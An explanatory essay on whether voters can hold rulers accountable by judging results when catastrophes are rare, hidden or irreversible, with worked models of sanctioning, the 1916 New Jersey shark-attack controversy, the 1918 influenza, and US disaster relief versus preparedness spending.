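# Judging rulers by results when the feared catastrophe leaves no record

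## How voters are meant to control rulers by judging results

Retrospective voting means voting for or against incumbents based on how things went under them. Since the 1960s political scientists have used the idea both to explain elections and to defend democracy against the old complaint that ordinary people know too little to govern themselves. Those who defend democracy this way accept that voters may understand nothing about interest rates or reactor design, but argue that they notice a slump or an explosion and can vote out whoever was in charge.

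The defence works best when outcomes are frequent and easy to see. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns disasters that are unprecedented or could happen only once, and harm that nobody notices in time. Whether voters can control rulers by judging results in such cases depends on how the method works in ordinary politics, which political scientists and economists have modelled in some detail.

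### The diner and the cook

In the *Politics* (book III, chapter 11), Aristotle defends letting the many elect officials and call them to account. He is answering the objection that only a doctor can tell whether another doctor treated a patient correctly, and that only people who know geometry should choose a geometer. He replies that a crowd of middling judges may do as well together as a few experts. He also argues that in some crafts the maker is not the best judge of the work. The person who lives in a house knows more about its faults than the builder does, and the diner judges the feast better than the cook.

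The modern version of this theory owes most to two American political scientists, V. O. Key and Morris Fiorina. *Democracy for Realists* (Achen and Bartels, 2016) gives a full account of the theory but ends by rejecting it. In 1966, Key described the electorate as an appraiser of past events and performance. Fiorina added in 1981 that voters need not know the government's economic or foreign policies. They need only work out whether their own lives have got better or worse, from signs such as jobs lost in a recession, sons killed in a foreign war, thugs in the neighbourhood or pollution in the water. On this view, politicians also gain, because an electorate that judges results leaves them free to try whatever they think will work.

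Key had been less confident in 1942. He noticed that Americans had punished presidents for hard times well before the national government could do much about the economy, and he suspected that voters were making the presidents scapegoats. He used his much-quoted phrase "a rational god of vengeance and of reward" to mock people who saw the electorate that way.

There is little doubt that voters respond to results. Gerald Kramer's 1971 study of 34 congressional elections between 1896 and 1964 found that economic ups and downs accounted for about half the variation in the vote, and scores of later studies also found a large effect. It is harder to say what good this does, but theorists have proposed two mechanisms. Sanctioning gives incumbents (the people or parties in office at the time of the election) a reason to try, while selection keeps the able ones and removes the others.

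### Sanctioning and selection

In the economist Robert Barro's 1973 model of sanctioning, voters can see everything a politician does and demand just enough effort to leave him indifferent between keeping the job and losing it. The model is weakest in the last term, when a politician who cannot run again has nothing to fear. Voters should therefore refuse to elect anyone to a last term, but that makes the term before it the last one, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier term, back to the first. To solve this, Barro proposed that parties reward good behaviour with later appointments.

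Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, removed the final term and, more importantly, took away the voter's view of what the politician does. His voter sees only performance, which is effort multiplied by circumstances. Each term then goes as follows:

- The voter sets a bar, *K*, that performance has to reach.
- The incumbent sees the circumstances, *θ*, and works out the effort that would reach the bar. This is *K*/*θ*, so it is large when times are bad.
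- If that effort costs no more than the advantage of staying in office over leaving it, he makes exactly that effort. Otherwise he makes none and accepts defeat.
- The voter looks at the performance and re-elects him if it reaches the bar.

Incumbents give up in all but the best of times if voters set the bar for reelection too high, and make little effort if it is too low. In Ferejohn's simplest case, where circumstances are equally likely to take any value between zero and one and the burden on the politician rises in proportion to effort, the best bar produces effort in half of all terms. Voters therefore remove half their politicians, although the model assumes all politicians are equally good. In a comment on the paper, Gieczewski and Li (2023) found that the solution was wrong to treat a constant bar as the best one. Voters get more effort early on if the bar drops over time, though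 the basic logic of the threshold still holds.

Ferejohn also found that voters lose control of the incumbent when each considers only his own share of what government provides. The incumbent then needs to satisfy only the majority that demands least, so voters compete to be part of it by lowering their demands until they demand nothing. Voters regain control if they agree to judge by some measure of how the whole country is doing. This problem at least does not arise with a catastrophe that strikes everybody.

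Under selection, voters don't need to threaten the incumbent. They look at the last term for clues about the next one and vote for whoever seems likely to do better. In Achen and Bartels's model of selection, voters' experience in each term is the incumbent's competence plus luck, and the best estimate of competence is the average over all the terms they have seen. If an incumbent is better than her rival by half a unit, and luck blurs the voters' estimate by one unit (one standard deviation), the formula gives her about a 69% chance of winning. If luck blurs it by two units, her chance falls to about 60%. Luck also weakens sanctioning. In their companion model, the most effort voters can extract is capped, and below the cap it is inversely proportional to the spread of luck, so doubling the spread halves the effort.

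The two mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, argued that once politicians differ in any way that affects performance, voters on election day have reason to consider only who will be better next. A set of lecture slides, *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019), illustrates this with a game. Office is worth 20 to a politician, effort costs him 10, and his effort is worth 5 to each voter, so the threat of removal should make him work. But suppose the incumbent has some quality that makes re-electing him worth an extra 2 to each voter, whether or not he made an effort. By the election, his term is in the past and the extra 2 is still to come, so sensible voters re-elect him. He can foresee this, so he makes no effort, and each voter gains the 2 but loses the 5 that his effort would have provided.

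Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014) argue in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* that voters are not always better off when they are better informed or more rational. Politicians change their behaviour in response to what voters know, and the change can help or hurt voters. Making voters more competent is therefore not enough to rescue the results-based defence.

There is evidence for both mechanisms where results are easy to see. Brazil limits its mayors to two terms, and in 2001 it introduced a national programme of payments to keep children in school. According to figures in the slides, the programme reduced school dropout by about eight percentage points on average, and by about two points more under first-term mayors, who could run again. That looks like sanctioning, and selection can hardly explain it, since the second-term mayors had already won re-election.

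Italian towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants pay their mayors more. A study found that these towns got better-educated mayors and lower spending per head. The pattern was the same for mayors who could not run again as for those who could, which suggests that higher pay changed who stood for office rather than how hard they tried. The study gives another possible explanation, that strong party loyalties left mayors with little reason to fear defeat.

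### How much effort a vote can buy

The sanctioning argument comes down to one inequality. Write *V* for the value of office to the incumbent, *c* for what an effort costs him, and Δ*p* for the rise in his chance of re-election that the effort brings. He makes the effort only if

*c* ≤ *V* × Δ*p*.

With the numbers from the slides, an office worth 5 can never motivate a ruler to make an effort whose burden is 10. An office worth 20 can, if the effort raises the chance of re-election by at least 50 percentage points.

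Suppose a government can take a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of some catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Over a four-year term, the chance that nothing happens is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, without the precaution and 0.999⁴, or 99.6%, with it. Even if voters are as strict as possible, always re-electing the incumbent after a quiet term and always removing him after a catastrophe, the precaution raises his chance of re-election by only 3.5 percentage points. He will therefore take it only if the effort is no more than about 3.5% of *V*, the value of office to him. For an effort of 10, *V* would have to be at least about 280.

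Real voters are less dependable than that. American presidents who run again have won about two-thirds of the time. If rulers are re-elected at that rate after a quiet term and never after a catastrophe, the precaution is worth only 2.4% of *V*.

The incentive is weak almost entirely because the event is rare. The same tenfold reduction in a common risk, such as cutting the yearly chance of a serious winter power failure from 50% to 5%, raises the chance of a clean four-year record from about 6% to about 81%. With the same strict voters, that effort is worth 75% of *V*.

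The size of the catastrophe does not affect the calculation, because an incumbent can lose office only once, whether ten people died or ten million. The public's interest in the precaution grows with the harm, but the incumbent's electoral incentive to take it stays at 3.5% of *V*.

This problem is less severe because politicians also act out of conscience and concern for their reputations and families. The inequality measures only the incentive that the vote adds. Many precautions are also easy for the person who orders them. The ones at risk of neglect are those that slow growth, take money from other purposes, or antagonize a powerful industry.

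### What judging by results needs

The defence assumes that a result occurs, that voters see it before they vote, and that they can trace it to something the incumbent decided. It also assumes that such results recur often enough for voters to learn from them, and leave voters able to act on what they learned. Aristotle's diner meets all these conditions. He eats the dinner, knows who cooked it, and can hire someone else tomorrow.

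When a catastrophe is rare, voters usually have no bad result to judge, because it usually does not occur. In the example above, about 96 of every 100 governments that skip the precaution would finish their four years without a catastrophe for voters to hold against them.

Politicians know when the next election is, so their choice of policy can depend on whether its results will be visible by then. Achen and Bartels describe a model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts in which the incumbent has private information that the policy voters want is a mistake. She is tempted to adopt it anyway if voters probably won't discover the mistake before the election and the challenger is strong enough to threaten her re-election. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, treat such pandering as a general drawback of making officials face re-election, and ask when it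 would be better to leave a decision to officials who don't face it.

Alexander Hamilton's remedy in the *Federalist* was a longer term of office, and the conduct of American mayors during the 1950s and 1960s gives it some support. Mayors with longer terms were more willing to back the fluoridation of drinking water against groundless local fears, though the comparison is weak because the group with one-year terms had only 11 cases. A longer term also helps only with consequences that arrive before it ends, and an event with a 1% yearly chance takes a century on average to occur.

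Voters can fail to notice even harm that is already happening. Fiorina included crime and pollution among the things voters can judge for themselves, but Achen and Bartels think these are poor examples. Few serious pollutants have a taste or a smell, and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency found little correlation between the public's ranking of environmental threats and that of experts. Gallup polls regularly found that most respondents believed crime was rising when rates had levelled off at very low numbers. If voters misjudge the crime rate, which they care about a great deal and hear about every day, they would probably do no better at judging a software weakness that no one has yet exploited.

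Even when a harm is plain, it is difficult to trace it to a decision. Achen and Bartels call it blind retrospection when voters reward or punish incumbents for events the incumbents could not have influenced. *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections* (Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) reports that research on natural disasters gives conflicting answers about how far voters do this.

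Recurrence matters in the selection model because the error in the voters' estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of terms observed, so halving it takes four times as many terms. Achen and Bartels put the life of a party system at 30 or 40 years before a major realignment, which gives a voter only a handful of terms to judge by. A party that never took the precaution could govern for all 40 years and still have a two-in-three chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

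### Why a record may be missing

Voters may have no disaster to judge for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

When a term passes without a disaster, voters cannot tell from results alone whether the government prevented one or never faced one. They would need to know what would have happened had the government decided differently. They can, however, see the burdens of any precautions it took, so an incumbent who prevents a catastrophe may look worse than one who was merely lucky.

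The harm may also be hidden or delayed. Someone who eats death cap mushrooms, for example, usually feels well for hours before falling ill. In such cases the facts exist, or soon will, and the difficulty is getting them to voters in time. Inspection, compulsory disclosure and longer terms can all help with this, but they cannot help with a harm that never took place.

A disaster may also leave no one able to judge the rulers responsible. Human extinction is the clearest case, but a seizure of power that ended elections would also stop voters from controlling rulers in this way. Both belong to a wider class of irreversible catastrophes, after which nobody can restore the previous state and any lessons come too late to prevent the loss. Some irreversible losses still leave an electorate. Voters who have lost a city can punish the government that lost it, and the next government may take more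 care with the remaining cities.

Retrospective voting is a kind of trial and error in which a country tries a government, looks at what happened, and corrects its choice. This works only if the country can survive its errors and put them right. If an error can't be put right, voters can replace the government but can't undo the harm, and if there is no later election, they can't even replace the government. The incumbent would also lose office in a catastrophe that severe, so the 3.5% still gives him a reason to take the precaution. That reason doesn't come from the voters.

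## The New Jersey shark attacks of 1916

Judging rulers by results works only if voters can tell which results the rulers influenced. Achen and Bartels's most famous evidence that voters can't do this comes from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people over twelve days in July 1916. They argue that, that November, voters along the shore punished President Woodrow Wilson for the attacks.

### Empty hotels and an election

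On 1 July a shark killed a swimmer at Beach Haven, a resort on the Atlantic coast. Five days later a hotel worker died at Spring Lake, about 45 miles to the north. On 12 July a boy died in a tidal creek at Matawan, well back from the ocean beaches, and so did a man who went in to find his body. Most scientists then believed that sharks did not attack people unprovoked, so the deaths shocked people, and newspapers across the country reported them.

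As Achen and Bartels (2018) recount in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, hotels and guest houses along the shore were about 75% vacant in the second week of July, on some of the best beach days of the year. Wildwood offered $1,000 to anyone who killed a man-eating shark. Atlantic County's congressman introduced a bill to give the federal Bureau of Fisheries $5,000 to exterminate the sharks. President Wilson, a former governor of New Jersey, was nearby with prominent members of his administration, and people blamed him for not solving the problem, although no president could have kept sharks away from the coast.

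Achen and Bartels used Wilson's 1912 vote as a baseline. That year Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft split the Republican vote, and in 1916 most of it went back to a single Republican, Charles Evans Hughes. In New Jersey, Wilson's share of the three-way vote in 1912 is therefore a good guide to his share of the two-way vote in 1916. Achen and Bartels asked whether he did worse than his 1912 share would predict in Atlantic, Cape May, Monmouth and Ocean, the four counties that depended on beach tourism.

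They made two adjustments. In the counties around Newark and Jersey City, Democratic party machines (organizations that traded jobs and favours for votes) were hostile to Wilson by 1916, so these counties got a correction of their own. Achen and Bartels also left out one of them, Essex, because its Democratic boss had already worked against Wilson in 1912, which spoils the baseline. For the remaining 20 counties, the formula that fits best, in percentage points, is roughly

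Wilson 1916 = 4.5 + 0.947 × Wilson 1912 − 3.2 (in a beach county) − 5.7 (in a machine county).

An ordinary inland county that gave Wilson 40% in 1912 should have given him about 42.4% in 1916, and a beach county with the same history about 39.2%. The 3.2-point difference has a standard error of about one point. If that standard error is taken at face value, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

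They then looked more closely at Ocean County, where the beach resorts stand on two narrow strips of land a few miles from the mainland towns. Residents of both areas did much the same jobs. Wilson's share of the vote barely changed in the mainland towns but fell by 10 percentage points or more in the beach towns.

### Ninety-seven attacks and 593 placebo tests

Other researchers had cited the finding more than 400 times when Fowler and Hall tried to reproduce it in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016). They reasoned that if voters punish presidents for shark attacks, the pattern should appear elsewhere. They collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 and compared the vote in affected counties with the vote in other counties of the same state.

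On average, the president's party did half a percentage point worse in counties where an attack happened, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fowler and Hall also tried counting the attacks rather than just noting whether one had happened, looking only at election years or at presidents seeking re-election, and treating a state's whole coast as affected. Of the ten estimates in all, six were negative and four positive, and none was as large as one point. One passed the usual test of statistical significance, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a result less than one time in twenty. Even if shark attacks had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent tests would pass.

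They also reran the New Jersey comparison, changing one choice at a time.

| Change to the county comparison | Effect on Wilson's share | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original version) | −3.2 points | Yes |
| Include Essex County | −3.4 points | Yes |
| Count only the two counties where people died | −2.8 points | No |
| Count every coastal county | −2.1 points | No |
| Drop the correction for machine counties | −2.3 points | No |
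| Use a list of machine counties from the 1960s | −2.1 points | No |

Combining such choices in every possible way gave 396 versions of the analysis. In 74% of them the effect was not significant, and in 91% it was weaker than in the original.

The result for the beach towns was even more fragile, because it depended heavily on leaving out one resort, Seaside Park. Achen and Bartels believed Seaside Park had split in two between the elections, but Fowler and Hall checked the boundary records and found that it had not. Including it shrank Wilson's loss in the beach towns from 12.8 points to 5.6, which was no longer statistically significant. When Fowler and Hall extended the comparison from 14 towns to 67, covering all four beach counties, Wilson did 0.4 points better in the beach towns than in the towns behind them. He also gained in both Matawan municipalities, where two of the four victims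 died.

For their most damaging test, they compared coastal and inland counties in a similar way in 593 state elections with no fatal shark attack in that presidential term or the one before. If the method were sound, about 5% of these placebo tests should have produced a significant result. Instead, 27% did, and 32% produced a gap at least as large as the one in New Jersey. The figures come from a 2017 draft of the paper, but Achen and Bartels quote the same 97 attacks and the same 27% from the version published in 2018.

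False alarms are this common because votes in neighbouring counties move together. The original method treats the four beach counties as independent evidence, but anything that matters along the whole coast, such as a shipping dispute or a popular local candidate, shifts all four the same way. The four counties then provide little more information than one would, so the true margin of error is much wider than the formula gives.

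### A condition about blame

Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general influence presidential elections. The 1916 attacks mattered because they cost many people their summer income and because people explicitly blamed the president. A typical attack has neither effect, so they would not expect it to change any votes. They also thought Fowler and Hall should have counted how many elections are swayed by some irrelevant event, not how many irrelevant events sway elections. The second number hardly matters for the health of democracy, since most events of any kind go unnoticed.

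This is a reasonable reading of their book, and it makes the figure of 97 attacks much less damaging than it looks. It also fits the gains at Matawan, since a creek town with no summer visitors had no summer income to lose. But it makes the theory harder to test. Achen and Bartels wrote that they "suspect" the vast majority of the other 96 attacks involved no serious losses and no blame, but they did not check. A fair test would sort the attacks by how much blame the president received before looking at the votes, and neither side did that.

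Achen and Bartels have the stronger case on several disputed details about New Jersey. Treating every coastal county as affected means including Hudson County, whose docks and warehouses attracted few holidaymakers. The list of machine counties dates from the 1960s, half a century after the attacks. When Achen and Bartels tried other corrections based on the state's politics at the time, such as the share of immigrants or the most urban counties, the loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points.

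Achen and Bartels's defence of leaving out Seaside Park is well researched. The land that became the neighbouring borough of Seaside Heights in 1913 had legally belonged to Berkeley, a mainland township, so Fowler and Hall assumed that its residents had voted in Berkeley. But Berkeley's only polling place was more than 11 miles away by two trains, and the first road bridge did not open until October 1914. When Seaside Heights got its own elections, the number of votes cast in Seaside Park fell and the Democratic share there rose by 10 points, as one would expect if mostly Republican neighbours had been voting in Seaside Park until then. Still, Seaside Park cast only 90 votes in 1916, and a result that changes this much with the treatment of 90 votes can't support a general conclusion about democracy.

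Achen and Bartels's answer to the placebo tests is less convincing. They pointed out that coastal counties often differ from inland ones for familiar reasons, and said that critics should name the other factor that hurt Wilson on the Jersey Shore in 1916. But the placebo tests measure how often unnamed factors produce a gap of this size, and that rate matters even if no one can identify the factor in a given year. Their criticism that the tests were crude is more convincing. Fowler and Hall applied one rule to 20 very different coastlines and made no allowance for local politics, which probably exaggerates how often a careful study would go wrong.

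A rough calculation shows how much the margin of error matters. If the attacks lowered Wilson's vote by about three points, a measured loss of 3.2 points or more would turn up about half the time. If they had no effect, and the gaps in the placebo tests split evenly between gains and losses, a loss that large would turn up about 16% of the time. The New Jersey result is therefore about three times as likely if the effect is real. Someone who gave a real effect a one-in-four chance beforehand should now think it about as likely as not. On Achen and Bartels's own margin of error, the result would be over a hundred times as likely if the effect were real, which would convince almost anyone. The true ratio probably lies between these figures, but with only four beach counties and one election it is hard to say where.

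Fowler and Hall also doubt that anyone would have written a paper reporting that shark attacks had not changed an election, so nobody knows how many similar ideas researchers tried and dropped.

### Droughts, floods and football

Achen and Bartels also supported the case for blind retrospection with a study of droughts and unusually wet spells throughout the twentieth century. They found that voters punished the president's party for them most of the time, though the size of the effect varied greatly between elections. They estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet, and that he lost seven states as a result. Fowler and Hall did not address this evidence, as Achen and Bartels noted in their reply.

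Droughts are a better test than sharks because they recur and do real damage to farm incomes. But they are a less pure test, because governments build reservoirs, insure crops and send aid, so a farmer who votes on the state of his fields may be judging something the government partly controls. The problem of neighbouring counties is also larger here, since a drought covers several states at once and voters in those states tend to share political moods.

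Boris Heersink, Brenton Peterson and Jeffery Jenkins examined a flood in a 2017 paper, *Disasters and Elections*. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, ran the federal relief effort after the great Mississippi flood of 1927 and became the Republican candidate for president the next year. They estimated that the flood cost him more than 10 percentage points in the counties it reached, even though the relief work had made him famous. The year was an odd one for such a test, since his opponent, Al Smith, was a Catholic whose candidacy drove many white Southerners out of the Democratic Party, in some places much more than in others. (Whether relief money wins votes back is a separate question, with its own large literature.)

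American college football seems to offer the cleanest test of whether voters judge incumbents by events outside their control, because nobody thinks a governor is responsible for the score. In 2010 Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo reported in *Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Evaluations of Government Performance* that when the local team won in the ten days before an election, the incumbent party gained about 1.6 percentage points in the team's home county. They suggested that a win puts people in a good mood, which makes them like whoever is in charge. In a separate survey during a basketball tournament, surprise wins raised approval of President Obama, but the effect shrank when the interviewers first drew people's attention to the results.

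Anthony Fowler, one of the critics of the shark study, and Pablo Montagnes argued in 2015 that the football result was a fluke. They reasoned that if football moved votes, it should do so most where people care about football. They found that the supposed effect was stronger in counties with less interest in college football. It was just as strong in parts of the state far from the team, and when the incumbent was not running again. Professional football, which more people watch, had no effect.

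Achen and Bartels countered that studies with other designs support the original result. Michael Miller found in 2013 that mayors do better when their city's professional teams are winning. In 2017, Ethan Busby, James Druckman and Alexandria Fredendall surveyed students at the two universities whose teams met in a championship game, and found that the outcome affected their approval of the president. This design avoids the problem of coastal counties because the researchers chose the game in advance and questioned people before and after it. But the survey measured approval a few days after the game rather than votes.

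In 2023 Healy's two co-authors, with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber, published a replication that followed a preregistered plan, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results. Fowler and Montagnes disputed their interpretation in the same journal and the team replied, but neither side persuaded the other. By then the argument had shifted from football to how to replicate a study of past elections, when new data arrive only one election at a time.

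Even if the football effect is real, it supports Achen and Bartels's argument less than they suppose. They exclude most shark attacks because nobody blamed the president for them, but nobody blamed him for a lost football game either. Football results would have to affect votes through mood, without voters thinking about who was responsible. Defenders of retrospective voting can accept a mood effect of about a point that cancels out over many elections, but they would find it much harder to accept that voters think about who is responsible and blame the wrong person.

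### What a sensible voter can learn from a disaster

In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg raised a different objection. They accepted for the sake of argument that incumbents lose votes after disasters they did not cause, but argued that this does not show voters are irrational, because a disaster changes what voters can learn about the incumbent. An official's incompetence is less likely to show during a quiet term than during a flood, which reveals whether anyone maintained the levees and whether the emergency services respond.

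An example shows how this can lose a governor votes without any voter making a mistake. Suppose voters think there is a 60% chance that their governor is competent and a 50% chance that her challenger is. If there is no flood during her term, they learn nothing new and re-elect her. If there is a flood, a competent governor handles it well 80% of the time and an incompetent one 40% of the time.

- The chance that she handles the flood badly is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 36%.
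- If she does, the chance that she is competent falls to 0.12 / 0.36, or 33%. That is worse than the challenger's 50%, so voters remove her.
- If she handles it well, the chance rises to 0.48 / 0.64, or 75%, and voters keep her.

The flood has therefore cut her chance of re-election from 100% to 64%, though no voter blames her for the rain. It doesn't lower voters' opinion of her on average, since 36% of 33% plus 64% of 75% equals the original 60%. The flood hurts her because she was already ahead, so new information could only reduce her chance of winning.

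An unpopular governor is in the opposite position. If voters start with a 40% chance that she is competent, she is certain to lose after a quiet term. If there is a flood, she has a 56% chance of handling it well, which would raise their estimate to 57% and win her the election. This suggests a way to tell the two theories apart. Under blind retrospection, disasters hurt every incumbent, but if voters are learning, disasters should hurt incumbents who were ahead and help those who were behind.

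The argument is persuasive for floods and hurricanes, where preparation matters and people can see whether it worked, but it is a stretch for sharks. Voters might have learned something from how quickly Wilson's administration responded, but anyone in New Jersey who read a newspaper could have learned it too, and Achen and Bartels measured the difference between the beach counties and the rest of the state. Learning would explain that difference only if shore residents saw much more of the government's response than other people did, or cared much more about that kind of competence. It seems simpler to suppose that they were angry about losing a summer's income, if they voted differently at all.

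### The influenza of 1918

Two years after the shark attacks, an influenza pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. It was near its worst in October 1918, weeks before the midterm elections. If voters punish rulers in proportion to their suffering, the places with the most deaths should have turned most sharply against Wilson's party. Achen and Bartels looked for this pattern and did not find it.

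The Democrats lost both houses of Congress that year, but they did not lose more ground where more people had died. This comparison would miss a penalty that fell equally on every part of the country. The country was also at war until six days after the vote, which gave people plenty of other reasons to vote as they did. But the shark comparison would miss a uniform penalty too, and Achen and Bartels still thought they found an effect there after four deaths.

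Leticia Arroyo Abad and Noel Maurer returned to the question during the COVID-19 pandemic, in *Do Pandemics Shape Elections?* They too compared influenza deaths with the vote in the 1918 elections, and found at most a small penalty for incumbents, even though the influenza pandemic was one of the deadliest events in American history.

Achen and Bartels explain the difference by whether people blamed the government. They argue that people's pain rarely affects elections unless politicians or organized groups turn it into a political problem. In 1916 shore residents could tell a simple story in which the federal government had failed to protect the beaches. In 1918 most people seem to have regarded the influenza as a misfortune that no government could have prevented, and no important candidate campaigned against the administration's handling of it.

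Fowler and Hall objected that Achen and Bartels would call voters irrational whether or not they reacted to a disaster. Achen and Bartels fault voters for reacting to sharks and also for failing to react to influenza, for which they thought "a rational electorate could reasonably have held its leaders accountable". The objection has force against using sharks and influenza to test whether voters are rational, but less against the claim about blame. That claim would be contradicted by a large and unmistakable penalty for a disaster that nobody had blamed on the government.

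The COVID-19 pandemic gives that claim some support. Donald Trump's handling of the virus was a central issue in the 2020 campaign, and his opponents spent months telling voters he was responsible for the deaths. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 US Presidential Election*, Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth compared counties and found that Trump lost votes where there were more cases. They estimated that he would probably have won with 5% fewer cases. But voters in 2020 also knew far more than voters in 1918 about what a government can do against a virus, so the campaign may not be the only reason for the difference.

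If Achen and Bartels are right, a government's chances of re-election depend less on the size of a harm than on whether voters have a believable account of who should have prevented it. Voters can believe a wrong account, as they did after the shark attacks, or lack one even when the government made questionable decisions. In the autumn of 1918, the army was still moving soldiers between crowded camps and packing them onto troopships while influenza spread among them. Wilson's doctor urged him to stop the sailings, but he let them continue.

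## American spending on disaster relief and disaster prevention

A president cannot stop a hurricane but can pay for levees before it arrives and send money after it passes. Disaster spending is a better test of voters than shark attacks or football games, because the government decides how much to spend and when. It also lets researchers compare relief, which follows a disaster everyone has seen, with prevention, which leaves voters less to see when it succeeds.

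### What won votes between 1988 and 2004

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether presidents gain votes from spending on disaster relief or prevention. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. They used federal accounts to separate programmes that help people after a disaster, such as payments for ruined crops and grants for clearing debris, from programmes that prepare for the next one, such as flood control works and firefighter training. They then added up what each county received in the three years before each election.

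Over the two decades to 2004, natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, which is less than a dollar per person. The gap also widened. Relief rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53. (These figures leave out the grants to fire departments that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which mostly concerned terrorism.)

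The study compared each county with itself over time, testing whether the president's party did better than usual there when the county had received more money than usual. It adjusted for the national swing, local damage and the party's previous share of the vote. Relief spending clearly helped the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the county, and each extra vote took about $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, its return in votes would be only about 15% of the return to relief.

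When Healy and Malhotra separated relief payments to individuals from relief money for public purposes, they found that only the payments to individuals won votes. They regard the reward for relief as a sign that voters respond competently to what government does, but that may give voters too much credit. A farmer who votes for the party that paid for his lost crops might be judging how well it handled the drought, or he might just be grateful for the money.

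They also tested several explanations for why voters did not reward spending on prevention. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, which counts against the idea that voters fail to credit a president for projects that take many years. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which is evidence against short memories as the cause. Larger projects, which should be easier to notice, did no better than small ones. They proposed two other explanations but did not test them. Journalists may cover rescues and ignore drainage works, and nobody can see the damage that a levee prevented.

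Presidents behaved as one would expect if they knew all this. A county received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of its vote that had gone to the president's party at the previous election. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern, nor did it vary noticeably with recent damage.

### From one dollar to fifteen

None of this would matter much if preparedness did not work. To find out whether it did, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, allowing for earlier damage and relief. An extra 1% of preparedness spending went with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. That sounds negligible, but the damage was so much larger than the preparedness budget that a tiny fraction of it was worth a lot:

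- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per election cycle, so a cut of 0.105% saves about $49.4 million.
- Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so an extra 1% costs $6.7 million.
- Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.
- A levee lasts for more than one cycle, so they added the later savings, reducing them by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear. The savings then run $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, and the whole series comes to about $15.

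On these figures, spending an extra dollar per person on disaster preparedness before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off.

The $15 estimate is rough. Taking the margin of error in the 0.105% figure at face value, the true value could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and if governments build the most useful levees first, the next one will save less. It also applies a percentage measured across thousands of counties to a national total that depends heavily on a few huge disasters. A levee that holds back an ordinary flood may do nothing against an extraordinary one, so the estimate is least reliable for tail risks, the small chances of very large losses. Still, even $3 saved for every dollar spent would be a good return, though presidents had no electoral reason to spend the money.

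### Requests for help that presidents refused

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Other researchers have found that voters at least judge relief with some care. A governor who wants federal help after a disaster must ask the president for a disaster declaration, and the president alone decides whether to grant it. When floods damaged homes in Livingston County, Illinois, in early 2008, Governor Rod Blagojevich asked for a declaration and President George W. Bush refused.

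*Make it Rain* (Gasper and Reeves, 2011) found that county votes for presidents and governors between 1970 and 2006 depended more on how the politicians responded to bad weather than on the weather itself. When a governor asked for federal disaster aid and the president refused, the governor gained votes and the president lost them, although the victims received nothing. If voters simply punished whoever was in office, both would have lost votes. Voters did also punish both for the weather itself, which looks like blind retrospection.

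Heersink and colleagues reran the presidential part of this analysis for the elections from 1972 to 2004 and then divided the counties by how they usually voted. Their estimates imply the following changes in the vote for the president's party, in percentage points.

| | All counties | Safe for the president's party | Competitive | Safe for the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical amount of damage | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
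| A disaster declaration | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| A refused request | −1.0 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −1.8 |

The first column supports Gasper and Reeves. A disaster declaration helps the president more than typical damage hurts him, and a refusal hurts him far more than the storm does. The other columns are less encouraging. Counties that usually supported the president's party did not punish him at all for a refusal, while counties that usually opposed it punished him for both the refusal and the weather. Voters seem to have noticed what the president did and then judged it partly by his party.

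The same thing happened after Hurricane Sandy, which struck the north-eastern United States days before the 2012 election. New Jersey's Republican governor, Chris Christie, publicly praised President Obama's response, but Heersink and colleagues still estimate that a safely Democratic county and a safely Republican one with the same typical damage moved about 1.2 points apart. Over the longer period, however, the evidence for partisan judgment comes mainly from elections under Republican presidents. Only three of the elections took place under a Democrat, and the pattern disappears in those.

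The large penalty for refusals also calls for some caution. The data record refusals by state, so every county in a state gets the same score, even those that stayed dry. Treating the counties as separate pieces of evidence makes the estimate look more certain than it is, as it did on the Jersey Shore. Presidents also choose which states to refuse, and Reeves found in separate work that they are more likely to grant declarations to closely contested ones. If a president tends to refuse states he has already given up on, some of the votes he appears to lose by refusing were already lost.

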